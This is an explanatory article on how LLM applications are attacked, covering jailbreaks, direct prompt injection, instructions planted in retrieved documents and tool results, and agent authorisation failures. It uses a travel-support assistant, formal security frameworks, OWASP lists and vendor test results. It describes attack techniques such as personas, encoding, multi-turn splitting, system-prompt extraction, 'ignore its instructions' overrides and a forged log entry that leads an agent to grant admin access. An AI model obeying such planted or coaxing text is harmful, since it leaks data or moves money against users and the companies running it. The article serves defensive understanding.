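# Direct jailbreaks, document injection, tool-result injection and agent authorisation as separate threats to LLM applications

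## How an LLM application reads text and takes actions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text. An LLM application is the software that a company builds around such a model. It collects text, sends it to the model and acts on the output. Some applications only answer questions. Others, which developers usually call agents, let the model request actions, such as looking up a record or sending a message.

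An LLM application can cause harm in four ways. The user may try to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Someone else may plant instructions in a document that the application retrieves, or in text that one of its tools returns. An agent may also take an action that nobody in the conversation had the right to request, even without an attacker. All four can produce the same wrong payment or leaked record, so they are easy to confuse, but a fix for one may not prevent the others.

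A travel company, for example, has a support assistant on its website. The company has loaded its policy documents into a searchable index and connected the assistant to three tools, which read a booking, issue a refund and send an email. Ana, a customer, has logged in to get her money back for a flight the airline cancelled.

### The text that reaches the model

The company writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the application sends with every request. For example, the assistant must handle only travel questions and pass refunds above 300 euros to a member of staff. Ana's text is the user message. The application may add retrieved passages, which are extracts from the policy index that match her question. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and gives its inputs, and a tool result is whatever the tool returns.

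Model providers sort this text by role. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled by source as system, developer, user, assistant or tool (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI reserves the system label for its own messages, so the travel company's standing instructions would go into a developer message. Most people still call these instructions the system prompt.

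This scheme has no separate label for retrieved passages. The Model Spec describes the user role as covering both input from end users and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A paragraph from the refund policy can therefore have the same label as Ana's complaint. If the application fetches the paragraph through a search tool, it is labelled as a tool result instead.

### One request from start to finish

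OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks tool use into a loop: the application sends a request that lists the available tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another tool call. With retrieval added, Ana's request goes like this:

1. Ana writes that the airline cancelled her flight and asks for a refund. The application searches the policy index and picks out two paragraphs on cancellations.
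2. The application sends the model the system prompt, descriptions of the three tools, the two paragraphs and Ana's message. The tool descriptions are text as well, and OpenAI's software inserts them into the system message.
3. The model returns a tool call that names the booking tool and gives a booking number.
4. The company's software runs the lookup, using the company's own access to the booking database, and adds the record to the conversation as a tool result.
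5. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model, which now returns a call to the refund tool with an amount. The software makes the payment and adds the confirmation.
6. After one more round for the confirmation email, the model returns ordinary text, and the application shows it to Ana.

When the model calls a tool, it proposes an action, which the company's code can carry out or refuse. The code, not the model, accesses the database and the payment system. The code can also supply some of the inputs. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values the application already knows, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no order number because the program adds it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also helps security, because text in the conversation can't change a booking number that comes from Ana's login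 session.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents, dates the standard machine-readable form of the tool call to 2023.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's part in the loop as a single expression:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

a_t is the action at step t, and f is the model. The inputs to the right of the bar are the user's prompt p, the record Tr_{t−1} of every earlier action and its result, and the memory M_t, which persists between sessions. Siu and colleagues include the system prompt in M_t. The tilde means the action is a sample from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. The booking record that entered the conversation in step 4 is still among the inputs when the model generates the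 refund call and the email, so a sentence hidden in that record can affect either.

The expression has no term for permission. Siu and colleagues represent permissions as a graph of which source may reach which resource. For example, a user may open her own calendar but not another user's. An application has to get that information from outside the model's text.

### Role labels influence the model but enforce nothing

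Before the model processes a conversation, software converts the messages into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The role labels become markers inside that sequence. The model processes instructions and data through the same computation, and no separate mechanism stops it from treating a sentence in a booking record as a command.

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a fragment of database code and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as code. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one input for instructions and another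 for data, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

Developers have instead tried to strengthen the labels' effect on the model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes three attempts. The instruction hierarchy trains the model to rank system text above user text and user text above tool text. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Spotlighting marks data with delimiters or a special encoding so that the model can tell it apart. All three depend on the markers arriving intact, which depends partly on the application. If the software that assembles the prompt lets through untrusted text that imitates a role marker, the model receives a forged marker among the real ones.

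Under OpenAI's Model Spec, tool messages and quoted text have no authority, and the model should disregard instructions in them unless a message with more authority says otherwise. OpenAI states in the spec that its production models do not yet fully match it.

Training can make a model more likely to follow higher-ranked instructions when messages conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training on practice conversations in which a lower-ranked message is meant to make the model break a simple rule from a higher-ranked one. A script then checks whether the reply kept the rule. On OpenAI's internal test of conflicts between developer and user messages, the trained version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95, up from 0.83. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and even if they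 are accurate, they show a strong tendency to follow the higher-ranked message, not a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives that input won't be run as a command.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the model and found that text sounding like a user's registered as user text even when it was labelled as tool output. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' text as tool output. If the label determined how the model represented the text, the classifier should have identified it as tool output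 almost every time. Instead, across the four models tested, it gave the text an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the readings showed the planted command registering more strongly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% where those readings were lowest and 70% where they were highest.

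Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary "does not exist" in the model's internal representation. This slightly overstates their result, since a classifier could not have learned to recognise the labels if the labels left no trace. They found that style outweighs the label when the two disagree. Their models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the largest commercial models. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation of instructions from data and proposes a test that estimates how much of it a given model has. On this view, separation is a matter of degree, and an application should not rely on it alone to prevent a stranger's text from triggering a payment.

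### Four routes to a wrong refund or a leaked booking

In the travel company's case, each route needs only a small opening:

- A customer types a message that persuades the assistant to set aside the refund rules, and it refunds a fare that the rules exclude.
- Someone who can edit a partner airline's policy page, which the company copies into its index, adds a line telling the assistant to email booking details to an outside address, and the assistant does so when Ana's question brings up that page.
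- A hotel writes an instruction into the free-text notes of a booking, and the assistant issues a refund after the booking tool returns those notes.
- Ana mistypes her booking number, and the assistant shows her a stranger's itinerary because the booking tool can open every record and no code checks whose it is.

The names for these routes came into use piecemeal. Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text that GPT-3 was told to translate overrode the instruction to translate it. Three days later, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to post absurdities and reveal its instructions.

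Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) used "indirect prompt injection" in the full title of *Not What You've Signed Up For*, their paper on attacks against real applications. It is now the general term for instructions planted in documents and in tool results. "Jailbreak" is the oldest of the three terms. It comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions, and chatbot users adopted it to mean getting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse.

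### Guardrails and where they sit

A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can block, alter or escalate what passes through it. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, a developer sets up a guardrail by choosing a risk to detect, the points at which to check for it, and the response. These guardrails use classification models to detect risks, so they also make mistakes.

An application has five places for such a check.

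| Position | What the guardrail examines | In Ana's request |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The message, before the model receives it | Her complaint about the flight |
| Document ingestion or retrieval | A document on its way into the index, or a passage on its way to the model | The two paragraphs on cancellations |
| Tool result | The tool's output, before the model receives it | The booking record and its notes |
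| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and inputs, before the code runs | The refund, its amount and the booking number |
| Final output | The reply, before the customer sees it | The message confirming the refund |

Products differ in where they place checks. Microsoft offers them on user input, tool calls, tool responses and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails library, adds retrieval and groups tool calls and tool responses into one category. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a check on user input can reject the message, which stops all further processing, or rewrite it, for instance to mask personal details.

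According to NVIDIA, the most common checks are on input and output. Instructions planted in documents and tool results enter between those two points. An input check that covers only Ana's message misses the hotel's note, and an output check runs on the reply after the refund has gone through.

A configuration mistake can create the same gap. In Microsoft's product, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model. If the developer leaves tool responses out of the agent's guardrail, nothing scans them, however strict the model's guardrail is. Microsoft still labels its two tool positions as previews.

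### Two basic measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers make 200 attempts to get an improper refund from the travel assistant and 14 end in a payment, the rate is 7%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as the goal. It would be higher here if the testers also counted conversations in which the assistant promised a refund but the payment code blocked it.

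For that reason, rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly. Ferrag and colleagues collected figures from eight studies published between 2023 and 2025, ranging from about 50% to 100%. The list mixes jailbreaks, poisoned document stores and backdoors that attackers build into a model, so it cannot show which threat is worst. It also covers older systems.

A detector is a guardrail that classifies text as an attack or harmless. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags as attacks. If the travel company runs 1,000 harmless customer messages through a detector and it flags 20, the rate is 2%. At that rate, a company that receives 5,000 harmless messages a day would block 100 of them.

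Some false positives come from looking at the text alone. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which may be routine tidying when the user asks for it and sabotage when a stranger has planted it, even if the wording is identical. The travel assistant has this problem whenever a customer pastes in an airline's email that says "please refund this passenger". A detector that flags every instruction in pasted text will block that customer, but one that flags none will also let through an attacker's instructions.

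## What separates the four threat categories

A check needs facts beyond the wording to tell an attack from a harmless request, and those facts differ between threats. The table has two rows for attacks typed by the user because they can break two different rules.

| Category | Who writes the hostile text | Where it enters | Who bears the harm | Rule broken | What a check must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
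| Direct attack: jailbreak | The user | The user's message | Usually people outside the conversation | The model must refuse some requests in every context | What the user is really asking for |
| Direct attack: direct prompt injection | The user | The user's message | Usually the company that runs the application | The developer's instructions outrank the user's | The developer's instructions for this application |
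| Document injection | Anyone who can edit a document that the application retrieves | A retrieved passage | The user, the company or both | A document has no right to give commands | Where the passage came from and what the user asked for |
| Tool-result injection | Anyone who can put text into what a tool returns | A tool result | The user, the company or both | A tool result has no right to give commands | Who wrote the text inside the result and what the user asked for |
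| Authorisation failure | Often nobody | Nowhere: the breach is in the action | The owner of the money or data | The requester, the agent and the task must all allow the action | Who is asking, what they may do, and whose record or account the action touches |

Coaxing the travel site's assistant into explaining how to make a nerve agent is a jailbreak, because no company's assistant should explain that. If a customer instead talks it into an unapproved refund above 300 euros, that is a direct prompt injection, because another company could choose to allow the refund.

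### Security depends on the context of an action

Siu and colleagues published a formal framework for these differences in March 2026, and most of the same team defended it in July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their ICML paper, *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), argues that researchers define agent security wrongly because they judge actions by their content. The two papers agree on the outline but differ on some definitions.

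In both papers an action is secure or insecure only relative to a context. In March Siu and colleagues wrote the context at step t as

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

The first three terms are the prompt, the record of earlier steps and the memory, which are the model's own inputs. The other three describe the world around the model. E_t is the state of the environment, such as the current contents of the booking database. S_auth,t is the set of authenticated sources, the users and system processes whose identity the application has verified at that step. G is the permission graph.

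An action is secure if it has four properties at once:

- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from sources with the right to give them.
- Task alignment: the agent may pursue its objective, and its run so far still serves that objective.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves the objective.
- Data isolation: the action moves information only where the permission graph allows.

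Siu and colleagues distinguish task alignment from action alignment with the example of a cooking assistant. If a user asks it to order ingredients and it starts shopping for a skillet because the recipe recommends a brand of pan, task alignment fails because the whole run has moved to a different goal. If she asks for recipe ideas and the assistant looks up her medical records to check for dietary restrictions, only action alignment fails, because the assistant is still working on recipes but the lookup goes beyond what she asked for.

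The application has to recheck all four properties at every step, because each tool result changes the context. A request that was safe when Ana typed it can lead to an unsafe refund three steps later.

### How each category follows from the framework

The definitions also use o_0, the objective in the user's prompt, and O, the set of objectives that the agent may ever pursue. The function H_a returns 1 if an action serves an objective and 0 if it does not. H_Tr does the same for the whole run so far.

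A jailbreak is a request for an objective outside the permitted set O (o_0 ∉ O). Source authorisation can still hold, because the user may be who she claims to be, but task alignment fails before the agent acts. Siu and colleagues give the example of an authenticated researcher who asks a biology agent how to weaponise anthrax. That objective is outside O for everyone, whatever their credentials.

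In a direct prompt injection, the objective is in O but conflicts with an objective the developer has set, which Siu and colleagues call o_system. The breach is H_Tr(Tr_{t−1}, o_system) = 0. In their example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm. An internal auditor might legitimately ask the same agent the same question. A model that resists jailbreaks can therefore still fail against direct prompt injection, because safety training can cover weapons but not one company's pricing policy.

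An indirect prompt injection, which covers both documents and tool results, starts from a source that has no right to command the agent. In the March paper, the definition has two conditions: at least one source s of the instruction is unauthenticated (s ∉ S_auth,t), and the action does not serve the user's objective (H_a = 0). The second condition excludes ordinary delegation. When a user tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website, "bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's objective.

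In July Siu and colleagues dropped the second condition and treated indirect injection as a breach of source authorisation alone. A case in their March paper shows why that might be necessary. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. The purchase serves the user's objective, so both kinds of alignment hold, but the choice of card came from the website. Siu and colleagues call this a security violation, yet their two-condition definition does not count it as an injection, and their combined formula for a secure action counts it as secure. The formula's source clause holds if the source is authenticated or the action serves the objective. Since the formula separately requires the action to serve the objective, the source clause can never fail on its own.

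The July definition covers the card example but, read literally, also wrongly covers the agent that bakes at 350°F. A usable rule would have to separate the choices a user leaves to a page, such as the oven temperature, from those she keeps for herself, such as which card to use. The travel assistant also lacks this distinction, so if a hotel's note redirects Ana's refund to another account, the payment still looks like the refund she requested.

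The framework does not give authorisation failure a single definition, because authorisation can be missing in several ways. The requester may lack a permission that the agent has, which makes the agent a confused deputy, or the task may not call for the action, as with the medical records. When Ana mistypes her booking number, she is already logged in, her objective is legitimate, and looking up a booking is a normal step towards it. The clear breach is of data isolation, because the permission graph does not connect the stranger's booking to Ana.

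Document injection and tool-result injection are alike in all four properties. Both rely on text from an unauthenticated source. In practice, they differ in who can plant the text and when it can be checked. A company can scan a policy page before adding it to the index, but the hotel's note may not reach the application until the middle of Ana's request.

The application also has to track who wrote a piece of text, not just which tool returned it. In the cooking example, Siu and colleagues list the pantry database tool among the authenticated sources. If the travel company treated its booking tool that way and labelled each result by the tool that returned it, a stranger's note would inherit the tool's trusted status.

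### The same deletion in two contexts

The smallest test case in both papers is an instruction to delete the file with ID 13. If the file's owner gives the instruction, all four properties hold and the agent should delete the file. If the agent reads the same instruction in an untrusted document while doing other work for the owner, source authorisation fails.

The papers disagree about whether action alignment also fails. In July, Siu and colleagues measured action alignment against the objective the agent is currently pursuing. When the agent deletes the file, it has already adopted the document's objective, and the deletion serves that objective, so action alignment holds and task alignment fails. The March definition measures the action against the user's original request, so action alignment fails as well.

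A tool-call monitor that compares each call with the agent's current plan will approve the deletion once the document has changed the plan, but one that compares the call with the owner's request has a chance of stopping it.

To show that file 13 is not an unusual case, one of the authors of the July paper went through every injection task in two benchmarks by hand. AgentDojo, which supplied 27 tasks, tests agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. WASP, which supplied 18, tests agents that use the websites GitLab and Reddit. For all 45, the author could describe a situation in which an authenticated user might plausibly request the same action. Some of the pairs are ordinary:

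- A planted instruction to change the recipient of a recurring payment matches a tenant's update after a new company takes over the building.
- Adding an outsider to a software project as an owner could be the arrival of a new technical lead.
- A login code forwarded to someone else may be going to a spouse.

A legitimate version of other cases is harder to find. For example, a house buyer might send $30,000 in instalments below $10,000 to stay under a daily transfer limit.

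The check shows less than Siu and colleagues claim. The same person wrote the scenarios and judged whether they were plausible, and the check required only one innocent reading, which is easy to find. That is enough to show that the text of these tasks cannot prove an attack, but the check did not measure how often users make such requests. If almost nobody asks an agent to post every Slack channel to an outside website, a company could block that action based on its content and lose very little.

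The check also covers only injection tasks. In principle, a jailbreak may be identifiable from its content alone, because the definition rules out any context that would make the request acceptable. Siu and colleagues argue that content filters have a limit that better classifiers can't remove. Their argument is strong for planted instructions but much weaker for jailbreaks such as requests to weaponise anthrax.

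### Why one incident can belong to two categories

Direct jailbreaks, document injection and tool-result injection are routes by which hostile text reaches the model. An authorisation failure is a missing check on what the agent does, so a single incident can be both an injection and an authorisation failure.

For instance, a hotel's note tells the assistant to refund a booking that belongs to someone else, and the payment code refunds any booking number it receives. Either a filter on tool results or a check that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer could have stopped this. The authorisation failure can also occur without hostile text, as with Ana's mistyped number, and an injected note can persuade the assistant to praise the hotel without causing any forbidden action.

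In the July paper Siu and colleagues follow one incident through all four properties. A help-desk agent is investigating why a user named Bob cannot log in:

1. It reads a support log with a forged entry that calls Bob a verified administrator, and it believes the entry. Source authorisation fails.
2. It changes its plan from investigating the login to giving Bob administrator access. Task alignment fails.
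3. It runs the command that grants the access, which does not serve the investigation. Action alignment fails.
4. It records in its memory that Bob is an administrator, and a later session trusts him accordingly. Data isolation fails.

A successful check at any of these points would have stopped the attack. It is a tool-result injection by route and an authorisation failure by effect. If an incident report allowed only one label, it would omit either the route or the effect, and the company could fix the log filter but leave the agent able to create administrators.

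### The case for fewer categories

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader definition of prompt injection, which several agent benchmarks have adopted. Siu and colleagues summarise the attack as inserting a prompt into data so that the application performs the injected task instead of the intended one. The data may come from the user or from outside, so the definition covers both direct and indirect injection. Neil Gong co-authored both this definition and the March framework that criticises it.

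Siu and colleagues object that, under the definition, "bake at 350°F" and "email all data" could count as the same kind of event. This seems too harsh, because the injected task has to replace the intended one, and an oven temperature doesn't replace the user's task. Their own notation for the definition includes the condition that the action does not serve the user's objective, which already excludes the recipe.

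Their better objection is that the broad definition leaves out who has the right to give commands. This matters little in a benchmark, because the testers planted the text and know where it came from. It matters more when choosing a defence. Verifying the source of a command cannot stop a direct prompt injection, because Ana really is the logged-in customer. But a defence cannot identify an indirect injection by its wording alone, because the same words would be legitimate if they came from Ana.

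A second way to reduce the number of categories is to merge injection with authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes injection defence and authorisation as "the same problem seen from two directions". On this account, an injected instruction matters because it uses the user's authority to read a file or move money. The damage then depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, regardless of how well the instruction is worded. Even a perfect detector would establish only that untrusted text is present, not whether the action was authorised.

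This view is useful because it allows a check that doesn't require anyone to judge whether text looks malicious. For example, Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent that has just read untrusted content should need fresh approval before it changes anything. Under this rule, the travel assistant would need someone to confirm a refund after reading the hotel's notes.

But the merger does not cover all the cases. One AgentDojo task plants an instruction to tell the user that a certain hotel is gorgeous and that she should visit it. The agent is allowed to recommend hotels, so a permission check would let the recommendation through even though a stranger wrote it. A jailbreak that produces dangerous text without calling a tool would also pass the check. Conversely, Ana's mistyped number is an authorisation failure that involves no injection.

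Surapani and colleagues' classification supports keeping the categories apart. They list direct injection, indirect injection, injection that spreads between agents and injection stored in memory, identify the boundary each one crosses, and add that "defenses against one do not address the others". They also show that a permission check can limit the damage from an injection. Injection and authorisation are therefore closely connected, but a company still has to test for each.

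Siu and colleagues argue that ordinary access control is not enough. A permission system can check that the agent may issue refunds on Ana's behalf, but it usually cannot determine whether a particular refund came from Ana's request or from a note that the agent read while handling her request.

### The framework describes ideal checks

To apply these definitions exactly, an application would need five functions that nobody has fully built. Three of them (H_a, H_Tr and H_p) assess objectives, and H_p extracts the objective from the user's prompt. The fourth, the instruction attribution function, identifies which inputs caused an action, and the fifth traces each input to its source. Siu and colleagues call these oracle functions and compare them to the ideal components that cryptographers use to specify what a protocol should achieve.

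Instruction attribution is the hardest. Existing methods for finding which input led the model to propose an action, such as a refund, are coarse. There may not be a clear answer, since the framework defines an instruction as an input that caused an action, while inputs influence actions to different degrees. For the objective functions, developers can ask a second language model whether an action fits the request, but Siu and colleagues warn that its judgments may be inconsistent, especially on text written to mislead it.

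The authenticated sources and the permission graph are much easier to supply, since login systems and access controls already hold that information. Ordinary code can therefore check the authorisation row of the table more directly than the other rows. To catch Ana's mistyped number, the code only has to compare the booking's owner with the logged-in customer.

Siu and colleagues respond to the criticism that these properties are impractical by saying that each already has at least one rough approximation in use. For example, input filters and the separation of trusted from untrusted components approximate source authorisation, and keeping sessions separate approximates data isolation. An operator can invest in whichever property matters most for its application.

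Even perfect oracles would leave gaps. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open that folder to everyone, exposing the file even though each step could serve the task. The framework also assumes one agent working for one user, so it does not specify how permission passes between agents. Siu and colleagues found that the attacks documented in 87 papers each broke at least one of the four properties, but do not claim the list is complete.

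### How the industry lists divide the same threats

Security teams are more likely to encounter these threats in lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit that keeps separate lists for LLM applications and agents. The current LLM list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

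Respan, which sells security testing, summarises the OWASP entries in its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection is any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from the user, a retrieved document or a tool. This single entry covers everything in the first four rows of the table above. Excessive agency is the weakness that lets a damaging action go ahead, whatever made the model misbehave, and its causes are too many functions, too many permissions or too little human confirmation. So OWASP also separates how an attack enters from the missing check on the action, but it does not distinguish between the entry routes.

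A company that tests "prompt injection" as a single item could therefore try only attacks typed by the user and mark the entry as done. The entry for vector and embedding weaknesses covers a different retrieval problem. If several customers share one index and the search ignores their permissions, one customer can receive another's document, even if nobody planted an instruction in it. By the definitions used here, that is an authorisation failure on the document path.

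OWASP (2025) released the agentic list in December and highlighted three of its entries: agent behaviour hijacking, tool misuse and exploitation, and identity and privilege abuse. The first is a change in what the agent is trying to do, and the other two are misuses of its powers. OWASP also lists memory and context poisoning as a separate entry, ASI06. Under the table's categories, this would begin as a document or tool-result injection, but the planted text stays in the agent's memory and can take effect in a later session.

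According to Respan, the LLM list applies while the model is one component of an application, and the agentic list applies instead once the model has tools, lasting memory and effects on other systems. The travel assistant fits both descriptions. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's glossary, advises using both lists as soon as a system can call a tool, and notes that prompt injection and excessive agency recur throughout the agentic list.

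Overlap between categories may also affect OWASP's rankings. According to Respan, OWASP based a quarter of the 2026 ranking on recorded incidents and the rest on a community vote. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The project's leaders attribute this to companies defending hard against it. The count may also be low because incident databases record the result, such as a leak or an unauthorised change, but not the text that led to it, which would put some injections under other headings.

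OWASP maps its LLM list to its agentic list and to outside frameworks, including those from NIST (the US standards institute) and MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems). These mappings help a team find related guidance, but linked entries do not necessarily cover the same cases. OWASP's numbering also changes between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so a test report has to give the year as well as the number.

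## Attacks typed by the user

In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. Ana types a message, reads the reply and can try again seconds later. If the assistant refuses, she may learn from its wording which part of the request to change. She can open a new conversation so that the model no longer receives her failed attempts. She can also resend the same message, which may succeed the next time because the model samples its replies. Someone who plants text in a hotel's booking notes usually has to wait for another customer's request, and may never find out what the assistant did with the text.

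A detailed refusal can give the user useful information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one example in which the model declined to help with coordinated fake posting on social media, but explained its refusal in such detail that a user could have learned how platforms usually detect such posts.

### A forbidden answer and a forbidden refund

Suppose Ana attempts a jailbreak by asking the travel assistant how to get a weapon past airport screening. The company's rule that the assistant handles only travel questions doesn't help much, because this is arguably a travel question. Protection then depends on what the assistant's maker trained it to refuse.

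On another day she uses a direct prompt injection to try to get a 450-euro refund from the assistant, despite its 300-euro limit. The model's maker could not have trained it on this limit, which exists only in the travel company's system prompt. A model that refuses the weapons question every time may therefore still give her the refund.

Refusing the weapons question requires a general sense of what is harmful, while keeping to the limit requires the model to give the company's text priority over Ana's. A model that follows its system prompt closely may therefore still answer the weapons question if the prompt doesn't mention weapons.

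Siu and colleagues also count attempts to make an assistant reveal its system prompt as direct prompt injection. The prompt is rarely dangerous in itself, but the developer told the assistant to keep it confidential, and a user who obtains it knows which rules to work around.

Most techniques change how a request looks without changing its purpose. Some users wrap it in fiction or give the model a persona that supposedly has no rules. Others encode the wording to hide it, spread the request over several innocent-looking turns, or claim an authority they don't have. Ready-made templates circulate on forums and in public datasets. Attackers also automate the work by searching for strings of characters that make the model more likely to comply, or by having a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal.

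### What each defence examines

In **refusal training**, the developer trains the model on harmful requests before release and rewards replies that give no dangerous help. Once the model is in use, this defence can rely only on the conversation. In Siu and colleagues' terms, the training approximates the set of objectives that the agent may ever pursue, and a jailbreak succeeds where the approximation is wrong. Developers reduce these errors by training against attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to make the model more resistant to malicious instructions while preserving its ability to complete legitimate tasks.

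**Instruction-hierarchy training** is the part of the model's training most relevant to the 300-euro limit, because the limit and Ana's request arrive under different labels. It can also help against jailbreaks if the developer writes the safety rules into the system prompt. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers the training of GPT-5 Mini described earlier. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the trained model's rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.7%, down from 6.6%, and it remained as helpful. The policy makes a harmful request a conflict between the developer and the user, which the model had been trained to resolve.

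**Input classifiers** check the user's message and sometimes the earlier conversation. They work best on attacks that resemble known ones, and an encoding or a fictional frame can hide an attack's purpose. They are also unlikely to stop the refund, because a classifier without the company's policy can't distinguish a request for 450 euros from any other refund request.

**Output classifiers** check the model's reply. Advice on hiding a weapon looks similar whether Ana asked for it plainly or as part of a story, so an output classifier can catch attacks whose wording got past the input check. It may fail if she also persuades the model to disguise the answer. It can't stop an attack that triggers a refund, because the confirmation message looks legitimate and comes after the payment.

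These classifiers can provide so much of a model's protection that Anthropic sells the same underlying model at two levels of protection, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

**Account-level monitoring** checks for patterns across a user's messages and conversations. Ten refused requests followed by a success are more suspicious than the successful message alone, and opening a new conversation doesn't erase them from the account's history. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. It tested this safeguard on self-harm and violence cases in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

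Monitoring has to link the attempts to one person, so an attacker with several accounts can weaken it. Linking them is also harder when the application is built on someone else's model. The model's provider may see only a stream of requests from the travel company, while the company knows which came from Ana. Both may miss her repeated attempts unless the company does some of the monitoring itself, for instance by counting refused refund requests per customer.

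### Why checking the source doesn't help

Ana has logged in and may write to the assistant, so checking who sent the message does not flag the weapons question or the 450-euro request.

The application can still use her login to check what she is allowed to do, though this doesn't test whether she wrote the message. If she types that she is a supervisor, the application can look up her account and find that she is a customer. The company can also put the 300-euro limit in the payment code, which would then block the refund even if she had convinced the model. No comparable limit exists for the weapons answer, because the text itself is harmful.

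### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September and tested it against jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect it in production. One test measured the share of attacks Astra refused from a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cyber harms. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data.

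Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often. Using a new attacker makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks in its training. The comparison with older models is less informative because the attackers had targeted those models, and OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores were expected.

The other jailbreak test is closer to Ana's position. An automated attacker holds a conversation with the model, responds to its answers and changes strategy. OpenAI counts the model as successful over n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, so the score can only stay level or fall as n grows. Astra again improved on earlier models, this time against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This test provides better evidence than the fixed set, although OpenAI designed both the attackers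 and the grading.

OpenAI separately tested direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of the time, which OpenAI describes as saturating the test. This rate applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. The attacks came from GPT-Red's automated evaluations, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model. OpenAI describes held-out attackers for both jailbreak tests but not for this one.

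The test also covers only conflicts between instructions. If the company's policy allows refunds for cancelled flights and Ana falsely claims hers was cancelled, she isn't asking the assistant to break a rule. A model that follows the company's instructions perfectly could still refund her unless it checks the booking record.

A company's scores on its own test are easier to trust when it has also run the test on another company's models. OpenAI once ran its instruction-hierarchy tests on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which performed well and handled conflicts between system and user messages better than the other models tested. But those models are now several generations old.

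### Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic first sends the model single-message harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counts the replies that do not facilitate the harm. It measures the rate of false refusals with a matching set of sensitive but legitimate requests. Like OpenAI, it switches off the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes.

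| Model | Harmless replies, API | Harmless replies, claude.ai | False refusals, API | False refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

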